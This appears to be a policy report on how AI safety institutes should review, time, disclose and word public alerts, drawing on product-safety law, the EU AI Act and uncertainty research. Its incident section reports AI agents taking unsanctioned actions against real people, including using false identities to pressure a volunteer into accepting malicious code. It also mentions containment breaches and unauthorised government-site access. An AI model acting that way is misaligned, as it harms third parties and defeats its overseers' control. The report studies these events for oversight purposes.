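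Companies see the right to sue before publication as one of the section's most important protections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act*. If the CPSC publishes inaccurate information that damages a product's reputation, the agency must retract it in an equivalent manner. But a retraction doesn't bring back every customer, so it is better to catch the error before publication.

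CPSC (2026) reports that under Acting Chairman Peter Feldman the agency issued a record number of warnings without companies' agreement, and cites this as proof that it needs no change in the law. Companies clearly have no absolute veto, but the figures don't show how long the warnings took or how many people were hurt in the meantime. Some of the warnings may also have been exempt from the notice period because they concerned products that broke safety rules.

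The Peloton case partly supports both sides. The statutory notice period cannot account for all 30 days between Foley's statement and the warning, because a full 15-day notice sent on 18 March would have ended on 2 April. CPSC also needed time to investigate, and Peloton held some of the evidence. But the company had a legal right to contest every sentence before publication, which must have made it harder for CPSC to end the discussion.

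An AI agency should copy the duty to check accuracy and hear from the company, but not the open-ended negotiation. It could accept only factual corrections that are supported by evidence and submitted by a fixed deadline. It should then publish any objections it rejected and explain why. Parents who read the Peloton notice saw both an instruction to stop using the treadmill and a statement that it was safe, and some may have believed the statement because it was more convenient.

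A fixed 15-day notice period would work badly for AI. If AISI and CAISI had notified Moonshot on the day it released Kimi K3, they could not have published until 31 July, four days after the company planned to release the model's parameters.

### Review and speed in AI publications

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a general rule giving developers the right to see or comment on a draft. A developer that offers early access can ask for that right in its agreement with the institute, but the maker of an open-weight model may have no agreement. An American company might therefore get mistakes about its model corrected before publication, while a Chinese company would have to complain afterwards. Even if every correction were justified, the remaining errors would mostly disadvantage the Chinese company. Both institutes should give every developer they name the same number of hours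 to respond to a draft.

The International AI Safety Report handles the conflict between speed and review by publishing both a full report and shorter Key Updates, which each cover only part of the subject. An update in October 2025 covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and another in November covered technical safeguards and risk management.

Dividing the subject lets the writers update one part without revising the rest. But an official who read only the October update would have learned more about the dangers than about the available protections. An update should name its reviewers, because readers may otherwise assume that everyone involved in the full report has approved the update.

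The table compares three AI publications with two product warnings.

| Publication | Counted from | Time taken | Known checks or contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Model's release | 7 days | Two institutes worked together and labelled the result preliminary |
| BSI on Kaspersky | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 19 days | The BSI coordinated with the Interior Ministry |
| CPSC on the Tread+ | Peloton's statement about the death | 30 days | CPSC had to check accuracy and print the company's comments |
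| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Model's release | About a month | CAISI printed the developer's claims beside its own results |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Cut-off for evidence | About nine weeks | More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel |

The starting points differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. The Kimi K3 assessment was quick partly because it covered only two tests. Involving two institutes was useful, but it would not count as peer review under OMB's bulletin because both helped produce the assessment.

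### A procedure with three routes

An agency could decide in advance which checks each type of publication needs. The times below are suggestions, since no AI agency has enough experience to show what works best.

| Check | Alert (within two days) | Preliminary assessment (one to two weeks) | Full assessment (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal replication | A second tester recalculates the figures and reads the records behind the main claim | The second tester also reruns the most important test | Another team repeats the main tests |
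| Developer's fact check | A few hours | Two working days | Two weeks |
| Outside peer review | Within 30 days after publication | Two or three confidential letters before publication | A panel, with its report and the agency's answers published |
| Security review | Before publication | Before publication | Before publication |
| Minister | Receives the final text shortly beforehand | Receives the final text a day beforehand | Receives the final text a few days beforehand |

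Even the most urgent alert should go through the second tester, the developer and the security reviewer. These checks can run at the same time and may take only a few hours. If the developer does not answer, the agency should publish anyway and say that it tried to reach the developer. If there is good reason to think the developer is causing the harm or would destroy evidence, the agency should publish first and contact the developer afterward.

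An agency can publish an alert before outside peer review and full replication. It should list the missing checks in the notice and give a date for completing them. "Nobody outside the agency has reviewed this result, and we will publish a review by 14 May" is more useful than the word "preliminary" alone.

The agency should use the short review route only for warnings that readers can act on at once. A ranking of American and Chinese models can wait for outside reviewers. Most reassuring statements can wait too, because people usually lose little by taking precautions for another week. In the meantime, the agency can say that it is investigating and has not reached a conclusion.

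OMB allows only the head of an agency to waive or defer peer review. An AI institute could follow the same rule for its short route, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. The person who approves an alert should not have led the tests, since whoever led them may be too attached to the result. The approval should be a short written note that explains what harm could occur during a normal review and which checks the institute has postponed.

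Under this procedure ministers would see an alert but could not block it. They could reasonably object that they will have to answer to Parliament or Congress if the alert is wrong. Ministers should influence the rules instead, including how much precaution the agency should take, which they can set before anyone knows which company an alert will affect. A minister who disagrees with a particular alert can say so publicly under their own name.

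### When the short route becomes the normal one

Staff under pressure may start to call everything urgent, and CPSC's record gives this worry some support. In 2023 the agency issued 26 warnings without the companies' agreement, more than in the previous five years combined, according to Sedgwick (2025), a company that manages product recalls. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026) counts 422 recalls in 2025 and calculates that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated, which implies about 119 warnings. If the two counts use the same definition, such warnings more than quadrupled in two years and made up over a fifth of all the notices.

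CPSC once issued warnings without a company's agreement only a few times a year, but now does so routinely. On 15 May 2025 the agency announced that it had issued 28 recalls and warnings in a week, a record. Lawyers cited by Sedgwick noted that every action it announced that day lacked the companies' agreement, and that most concerned Chinese products. This doesn't show that the warnings were wrong or hasty, since CPSC can give a company its full 15 days and still fail to reach agreement, and some overseas sellers may never reply. An AI agency should therefore publish how often it uses the short route, with the home country of each developer, so that outsiders can see whether foreign companies get less of a hearing.

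The agency should also report how long each postponed review took and which alerts it exempted from review. If a review is late, the agency should say so at the top of the alert. It should not withdraw the alert automatically, because readers might take its disappearance as good news.

A faster normal review would further reduce officials' temptation to call an assessment an emergency. A preliminary assessment can go through proper review in a week if outside experts have already approved the test method, and a few of them have security clearance and have agreed to be on call. The agency would have to pay these experts to be available, which is a real expense for a center with a budget of $10 million a year, but it could share them with other institutes.

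An agency cannot quickly tell from the number of corrections whether unreviewed alerts are less accurate. Suppose it had to correct four of 20 unreviewed alerts and one of 20 reviewed alerts. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. An outside auditor could learn more by reading a random sample of the approval notes and checking whether waiting for a normal review would have left anyone exposed to harm.

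## Whom to tell first, and how much to disclose

An agency can do harm by telling people about an approved alert in the wrong order. Suppose a popular AI agent leaks passwords. If the agency announces this before the developer knows, attackers can exploit the flaw while the developer works on a fix. If it tells only the developer, customers stay exposed until the developer responds.

### The usual order

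Governments should normally first tell the developer and the people in immediate danger. The developer may be able to switch off a feature within hours, and a hospital whose passwords have already leaked can change them without waiting for a fix. Governments should then tell defenders and regulators, and after them the public. When the danger is urgent, the whole sequence may take less than a day.

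| Recipient | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix, restrict or withdraw the model | The full technical record |
| People in immediate danger | Disconnect the model, change passwords | Whether it has affected them and what to do now |
| Defenders, including other testers | Search their logs, block the behaviour, stop similar tests | The affected versions and settings, and signs of an attack |
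| Regulators | Demand documents, investigate, impose restrictions | The facts, the evidence and its weaknesses |
| Public | Take precautions, choose another product, question the agency | The finding, its limits and the advice |

Computer security researchers have long followed a similar order, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication, often 45 or 90 days later. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it quickly. AISI describes a comparable arrangement with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which it and the American center help the companies find and fix weaknesses and then share broader lessons.

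How long governments withhold details should depend on how quickly people can fix the problem. The British government's vulnerability-monitoring service has helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Details may therefore need to stay secret for little more than a week, instead of seven.

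Telling the developer first is less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, the agency should delay publication only as long as defenders need to prepare. Some weaknesses affect more than one company. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. An agency that finds such a technique should tell every affected developer on the same day, since telling only one would give it a commercial advantage and leave the others' users exposed.

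### When to change the order

If attackers are already using a flaw, the agency should tell defenders and the public at once, even if the developer has no fix. It should do the same when the people in danger cannot be identified. A free AI agent may have a million users and no record of who they are, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

If a developer might destroy evidence, the agency should tell a regulator before it tells the developer. If the agency's own tests caused the danger, it should inform an outside authority immediately, because it has a motive to delay.

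Early notice also gives some people an unfair advantage. Peloton's shares fell 10% after the warning about its treadmills, so anyone who knew in advance could have profited. An agency should keep the list of early recipients short and record when it told each of them.

### Details that help reviewers and attackers

When an agency publishes more details about a dangerous finding, outsiders can check it more easily, but some of those details can also help an attacker.

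Suppose a model can attack software used by 1,000 companies, and that half of the companies still exposed fix the software every five days. Attackers need three days to build a working attack if they have the technical details, and 20 if they don't. These figures are invented. If the agency publishes everything at once, about 660 companies will still be exposed when the attackers are ready. If it publishes the warning but withholds the details, about 63 will be.

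Companies may be slower to act on a warning they cannot check. If half of those still exposed fixed the software every ten days instead of every five, withholding the details would leave 250 exposed when the attackers were ready, still far fewer than the 660 if the agency published them. But if attackers already know the method, secrecy is harmful because it would leave about 616 companies exposed after a week, compared with 379 if the agency published the details.

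Much of the evidence is safe to publish. The number of runs, the model's version and settings, and the success rate help readers judge a finding but are of little use to an attacker. Working code, successful prompts and the names of vulnerable targets are far more useful to an attacker, so the agency should normally withhold them until the flaw is fixed.

It is harder to decide how fully to describe a method. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, publishing a detailed description may be nearly as risky as publishing the code.

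How much to disclose also depends on the subject of the finding. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed a fix, so an agency can promise to publish the details later. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen may stay useful for decades, so the agency may never be able to release them.

An agency that withholds evidence can let another country's institute or an independent testing organisation examine the full record in confidence and publish its conclusion. The agency can also release a small sample of its test questions.

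An agency that withholds a file can also publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, so that it can later prove it did not rewrite the evidence. Nobody could feasibly construct a different file that produces the same string. When the agency releases the file a year later, anyone can recompute the string and compare the two. A match shows that the file is unchanged, but the evidence in it could still be wrong.

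### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has a formal procedure for warning a regulator on incomplete evidence. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the scientific panel of 60 experts may send a qualified alert to the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Article 51 conditions for a model with systemic risk, a classification that would place extra duties on its developer. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The panel could therefore send an alert because a model is very powerful, without any sign that it has harmed anyone.

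"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel doesn't have to show that the danger is more likely than not. This is sensible because an alert restricts nothing by itself, so it belongs near the bottom of the ladder of measures. But the words "concrete" and "identifiable" require something more specific than a general worry that models are becoming too capable. Evidence that a particular model breaks out of the networks hospitals use to confine it would probably be enough.

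The panel must give reasons for its alert and include at least:

- the developer's point of contact
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the scientific panel's alerts to include a probability, the evidence against the suspicion or advice for users. The panel should include the probability and the contrary evidence anyway, because the AI Office has to decide how urgently to act. Article 90 also doesn't require the panel to check the facts with the developer before sending an alert.

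Under Implementing Regulation 2025/454, at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to an alert, because it can have serious implications for a developer, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), Springlex's unofficial copy of the provision. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. Because the majority is of members, not votes cast, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members took part, 31 of them, or 78%, would have to agree. In an emergency, that could be hard to arrange within a day. The panel may adopt more specific procedures, and it would be wise to include electronic voting at short notice.

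The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it there. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, must then inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers to investigate or restrict the model.

But the European Commission doesn't have to use these powers. Under Article 90, it "may" act, and there is no deadline. *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals explain a law and aren't binding. The recital also calls for a mechanism through which the panel can ask the Commission to require information from a developer. The panel could use this to check a suspicion before voting on it.

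A qualified alert goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Neither Article 90 nor the voting rule requires anyone to publish it, and the European Commission had every expert sign a declaration of confidentiality. A hospital using the suspect model would not learn of the alert unless the AI Office or a national agency issued its own notice.

This secrecy lets the panel raise a suspicion early without driving customers away from an innocent developer. It also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the Commission has ignored a warning. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing the number of alerts each year and how long it took to respond to each, and naming the models only after its inquiries end.

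### What the panel has done so far

The Commission appointed the panel's experts in June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by 31 July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. At its special meeting on 9 October, it discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor new models, and AI systems that help improve themselves.

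After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

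When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to that date mentions no qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel had not sent one, because the Commission has no duty to announce alerts.

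The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic shows that the AI Office can question developers without a public alert, but the law's scope may still cause it trouble. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the official is right, the Commission may struggle to act on an alert about an unreleased model until the model has escaped, when the warning would be much less useful.

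The requests for information also depend on developers answering truthfully and completely. The Future Society and two other organisations have urged EU leaders to follow those requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it.

People who know of a danger can raise it without 31 votes. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations. About 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, have proposed a body that would register significant AI safety incidents and make them public, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign, arguing that the recent incidents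 mainly reflected engineering mistakes, not an existential risk.

### AISI's report on its own tests

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to disclose a danger that its own tests had created. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

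In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, and the institute briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that day, according to Pinsent Masons. Before publishing its account, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published its account a week later, on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

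It was sensible to finish the clean-up before announcing the incident. One agent had left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, and an earlier announcement could have led other people to them. Waiting a week did the public little harm because AISI had already stopped the agents.

Other testers had more to lose from the delay. AISI describes its settings as common practice, so other organisations may have been running similar tests that week. AISI does not mention warning them privately in its account. On 29 July, it could have sent them a short message advising them to cut off internet access while it continued its investigation. Anthropic's experience suggests how such a problem can recur. Anthropic says all four incidents it found in its own review occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the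 internet.

AISI published a 35-page technical report and a shorter account for general readers, and admitted several of its own mistakes. Some task instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the test. The institute had not told the agents to avoid real people, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

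The shorter account leaves out the malicious code and does not name the open-source project or the people the agents contacted. Readers don't need these details to understand the danger, and publishing the names could have exposed the volunteers to harassment or further attacks. AISI also left five of the seven models unnamed in that account. None of the 19 actions came from those five, so naming them would have helped readers compare developers at little risk.

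AISI did publish how many times it ran each of the two models responsible. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity. The difference is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour in general, even though chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. Readers can see this only because AISI disclosed both the number of runs and the connection between them.

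AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. But Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". An agency that briefs a minister before publication should include the main uncertainty in the briefing, because many people will hear only the minister's version.

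An outside check was especially important because AISI was investigating itself. In August, AISI was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR. Anthropic also planned to assess the records of the Mythos 5 runs. It may know more about the model than anyone else, but it has a commercial interest in the result, so its assessment cannot replace METR's review.

The institute published two follow-ups in October. The first, on 1 October, described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. The August report had used the more neutral phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and given considerable weight to the design of the test, whereas the new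 title put more of the emphasis on the model.

### Separating a company's delay from a government's

AISI could inform the authorities on the day of the discovery because it had run the tests itself. But a government may not learn until much later that a company's agent has entered one of its systems. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan referred in October 2026 to an incident in Australia earlier that year, in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation.

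When the public hears about such an incident late, people can easily blame the government for the whole delay, even if it caused only part of it. Suppose an agent enters a government's tax website on 3 March. The developer discovers this on 2 April and tells the government on 16 April, and the government tells the public on 21 April. The public has waited 49 days. Nobody noticed the incident for the first 30, the developer knew and kept quiet for the next 14, and the government knew for only the last five.

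Each delay needs a different remedy. Better monitoring would shorten the 30 days, and the government may share responsibility for them, since its records might have revealed the intrusion. A legal deadline could shorten the developer's 14 days. The government's five days may be reasonable if it spent them finding and contacting the people whose information the agent had seen, but not if it spent them preparing a minister for interviews. A public notice should therefore give all four dates.

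In AISI's case, up to three days passed between the first unsanctioned action and its discovery, and another seven before publication. Ministers emphasised how quickly the institute had responded, which was fair for the hour after the alarm but not for the days before it.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

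A developer that waited 14 days, as in the tax example, would therefore meet California's deadline but miss New York's by 11 days. In either state, though, the report goes to a state office. A developer could comply fully without telling the website's owner, so the office needs a rule for passing warnings on quickly.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third case is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition might not cover an agent that copied private records from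 a government website but injured nobody.

SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary of incidents in anonymous, aggregated form. New York's law also provides for annual reports from a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

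Confidentiality encourages developers to report frankly, and an annual summary can reveal trends. But confidential reports don't alert the public, and a summary may appear a year after the danger and name no product. A state that receives only one or two reports in a year may also be unable to publish much without identifying the company. When a danger is urgent, a state should be able to name the affected versions and publish protective advice while keeping the rest of the report confidential.

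In October, Narayan announced that amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would deal with identifying and reporting near misses as well as serious incidents, Infosecurity Magazine reports. AISI's own incident was a near miss, so a rule limited to injuries would have kept it out of the record. How useful the British plan is will depend on who has to report and what counts as a near miss, which the government has not yet decided.

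### Advice from cyber-security agencies

National cyber-security agencies can reach defenders more easily than AI institutes can, because companies already look to them for warnings. In August 2026 the NCSC published a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about models that had taken unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive action on the open internet. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. He advised organisations to keep following the NCSC's guidance on security fundamentals.

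The statement relies on the incidents that others had disclosed and adds no new evidence. It also does not estimate how likely an ordinary company is to face such an agent. This matters little for the advice, because basic security is worthwhile against human attackers too.

AISI made similar recommendations after its own incident. It advised organisations to check outside code carefully, make the board responsible for cyber security, sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require their suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a British security standard. It also pointed to a joint call for action from the heads of the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

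This advice helps security teams prepare, but they couldn't use it to find out whether an AI agent had already entered their network. The NCSC is more specific about human attackers. In April 2026, for example, it warned that the Russian group APT28 was exploiting vulnerable routers to intercept traffic and steal passwords. An equally useful notice about an AI agent would describe the accounts it used, the traffic it produced and the dates it was active. AISI had gathered much of this information by August. The NCSC could send these details privately to GitHub, other software hosts and security teams within days, and publish them once the hosts had removed the accounts.

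## Wording the alert

An alert has to tell readers how seriously to take the danger. To do that, the agency must judge separately how probable the danger is and how good the evidence for that probability is.

Suppose two agencies each estimate that an AI agent leaks passwords in 20% of sessions. One agency has seen one leak in five sessions, and the other has seen 100 in 500. If each agency then sees the agent leak passwords in each of the next five sessions, the first agency's estimate rises to 60% and the second's to 21%. A company that must decide today can use either estimate, but it should expect the first one to change.

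The two judgements are easy to confuse. An official who writes "we have low confidence that attackers can control this agent" may mean that attackers probably can't, or that they might well be able to but nobody has tested it properly.

### Three official scales

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have written rules for wording uncertain findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. The IPCC's writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as a probability. Writers normally state the probability of an event only when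 their confidence is high or very high, so "likely" on its own in an IPCC finding also implies good evidence.

The IPCC's guidance note reserves probabilities for findings with strong evidence, which few new AI dangers would have. After one quick test of an AI system, an agency following the note might write only "limited evidence, medium agreement", which a hospital can't compare with its own threshold for action. The approach intelligence agencies use suits alerts better. They state a probability even when the evidence is weak and rate the evidence separately.

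American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It assigns a fixed term to each of seven probability bands. Analysts must also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, but they may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The directive does not define "high" or "low" confidence, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies use the terms inconsistently as a result.

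British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the yardstick and a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Assessments of an AI model would often get a lower confidence rating because its developer may release a new version within days.

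| | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | UK (PHIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% | About 55–75% |
| Term for a 17% chance | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Term for a 40% chance | About as likely as not | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| Term for a 60% chance | About as likely as not | Likely | Likely |
| Term for an 85% chance | Likely | Very likely | Highly likely |

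Other bodies define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists a range of 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO.

The differences would cause trouble in a joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3. If AISI and the American center agreed that a danger had a 40% chance of being real, a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility" and an American one would call it "unlikely".

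AI institutes already use some of these words. AISI wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, probably using "likely" in its everyday sense. The British yardstick defines "likely" as a 55–75% probability, but some underestimate was almost certain because the set-up included no elicitation specific to those models.

The American center limited its main claim about Kimi K3 to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" and used no probability word. This works for what testers have observed, but not for a forecast. The International AI Safety Report rates the evidence for some harms as robust, which is also the IPCC's top grade for evidence, but readers can't tell from that rating how likely the harms are to affect them.

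AISI could adopt the existing yardstick. The Cabinet Office's public *Risk assessment methodology* for the National Risk Register already uses it to score malicious risks such as cyberattacks. PHIA also expects analysts who use any other probability wording to explain what it means.

Analysts may not use a scale even when they have one. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. This is one person's impression, but analysts at an AI agency could easily skip the scale too when they are under time pressure.

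### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms for probability. They paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

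Without numbers in the sentences, 53% of the estimates fell outside the range the IPCC intended, compared with 41% with numbers. The table of definitions helped only a little. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each term could mean, and both fell within the IPCC's range about 14% of the time with the table and 6% without it.

Readers interpreted the terms as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and researchers found the same when they repeated the exercise in 24 countries. The problem was worst for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as a probability below 10%. Readers' median estimate was 33% when they saw only the words and 17% when they also saw the numbers. For "very likely", meaning above 90%, the median was 86% without the numbers and 90% with them.

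Words therefore work worst at low probabilities, where many AI alerts fall. In the invented case of the agent that outsiders might control, the chance of danger after one positive test is 17%, for which the British term is "highly unlikely". Some readers would wonder why the agency had issued an alert, while others might take the phrase to mean a one-in-three chance and switch the agent off.

The experiment used volunteers from only one university community and sentences only about climate. No group saw numbers without words, so the results don't show whether the words helped. Many readers gave answers outside the range even when it was printed beside the term.

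Budescu and colleagues recommend using both words and numbers, with wider ranges where the evidence is weaker. Their volunteers noticed the width, giving ranges for "very likely" that spanned 11 percentage points when the range beside the term was narrow and 23 when it was wide. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and finds that all of it criticises using words alone.

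*Verbal probabilities* explains that many organisations prefer words to numbers because they want to avoid false precision and an "illusion of rigor". That is a fair objection to an exact figure such as "17.4%", but not to a range such as "between 11% and 41%", which readers would not mistake for an exact measurement.

A probability doesn't help if readers can't tell what it refers to. "A 10% risk from this agent" could mean that one session in ten goes wrong, that one customer in ten will suffer harm, or that there is a 10% chance the flaw exists. An alert should name the event before giving its probability.

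### Whether admitting doubt reduces trust

Officials may fear that people will stop trusting an agency that admits it is unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a range, or with a vague statement that it was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

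In the online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and adding the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a range trusted the figure more than 44% of those who saw no uncertainty did, compared with 29% for the average person who saw the vague sentence. Trust in the people behind the figure fell less, by 0.03 standard deviations with a range and 0.21 with the vague sentence. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the people behind it.

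A best estimate followed by a range did not significantly reduce readers' trust in the figure in any of the experiments. In one experiment, a range without a best estimate and a "plus or minus" figure each significantly reduced trust. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement clearly reduced trust in the source, and the reduction was slight.

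A second study by the same team, with 2,309 people in the UK, is more relevant to alerts because half the participants read a forecast of deaths in the coming week. Giving the forecast as a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths a day did not significantly reduce trust in it or its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the forecast but not in the source.

These results are reassuring, but neither team found in its experiments that admitting uncertainty increased trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Reactions also vary from person to person. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a re-analysis of research on environmental health risks found that ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of people, and dishonesty and incompetence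 to 8–20%.

The experiments measured reported trust, not whether people followed advice. Their ranges were also much narrower than some that an AI agency would have to publish, such as the 0.3% to 45% interval for Kimi K3's success rate on the simulated network. An agency should still give its range, because a vague sentence reduced trust more in these experiments and German law requires the agency to disclose remaining doubt.

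### What an alert must contain

An alert needs seven pieces of information.

| Information | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model and version | Companies disconnect safe versions, or keep the faulty one because they think an update has fixed it |
| What the agency observed | Readers can't distinguish a test result from a suspicion, and security teams don't know what to look for |
| What it did not test | Readers assume the agency checked everything else and found it safe |
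| The probability and the confidence | Readers guess how serious the danger is and can't tell whether the estimate is likely to change |
| Who is affected | People who are safe take costly precautions, while those in danger think the alert is about someone else |
| What to do now | Some readers do nothing, and others stop using a product that they rely on for protection |
| When the next update is due | Companies drop their precautions too early or keep them for months |

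The agency should report its observations as facts and use probabilities only for its inferences. If an AI agent leaked passwords in nine of 40 tests, the alert should say that it did, not that it "may have". The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements, and to explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

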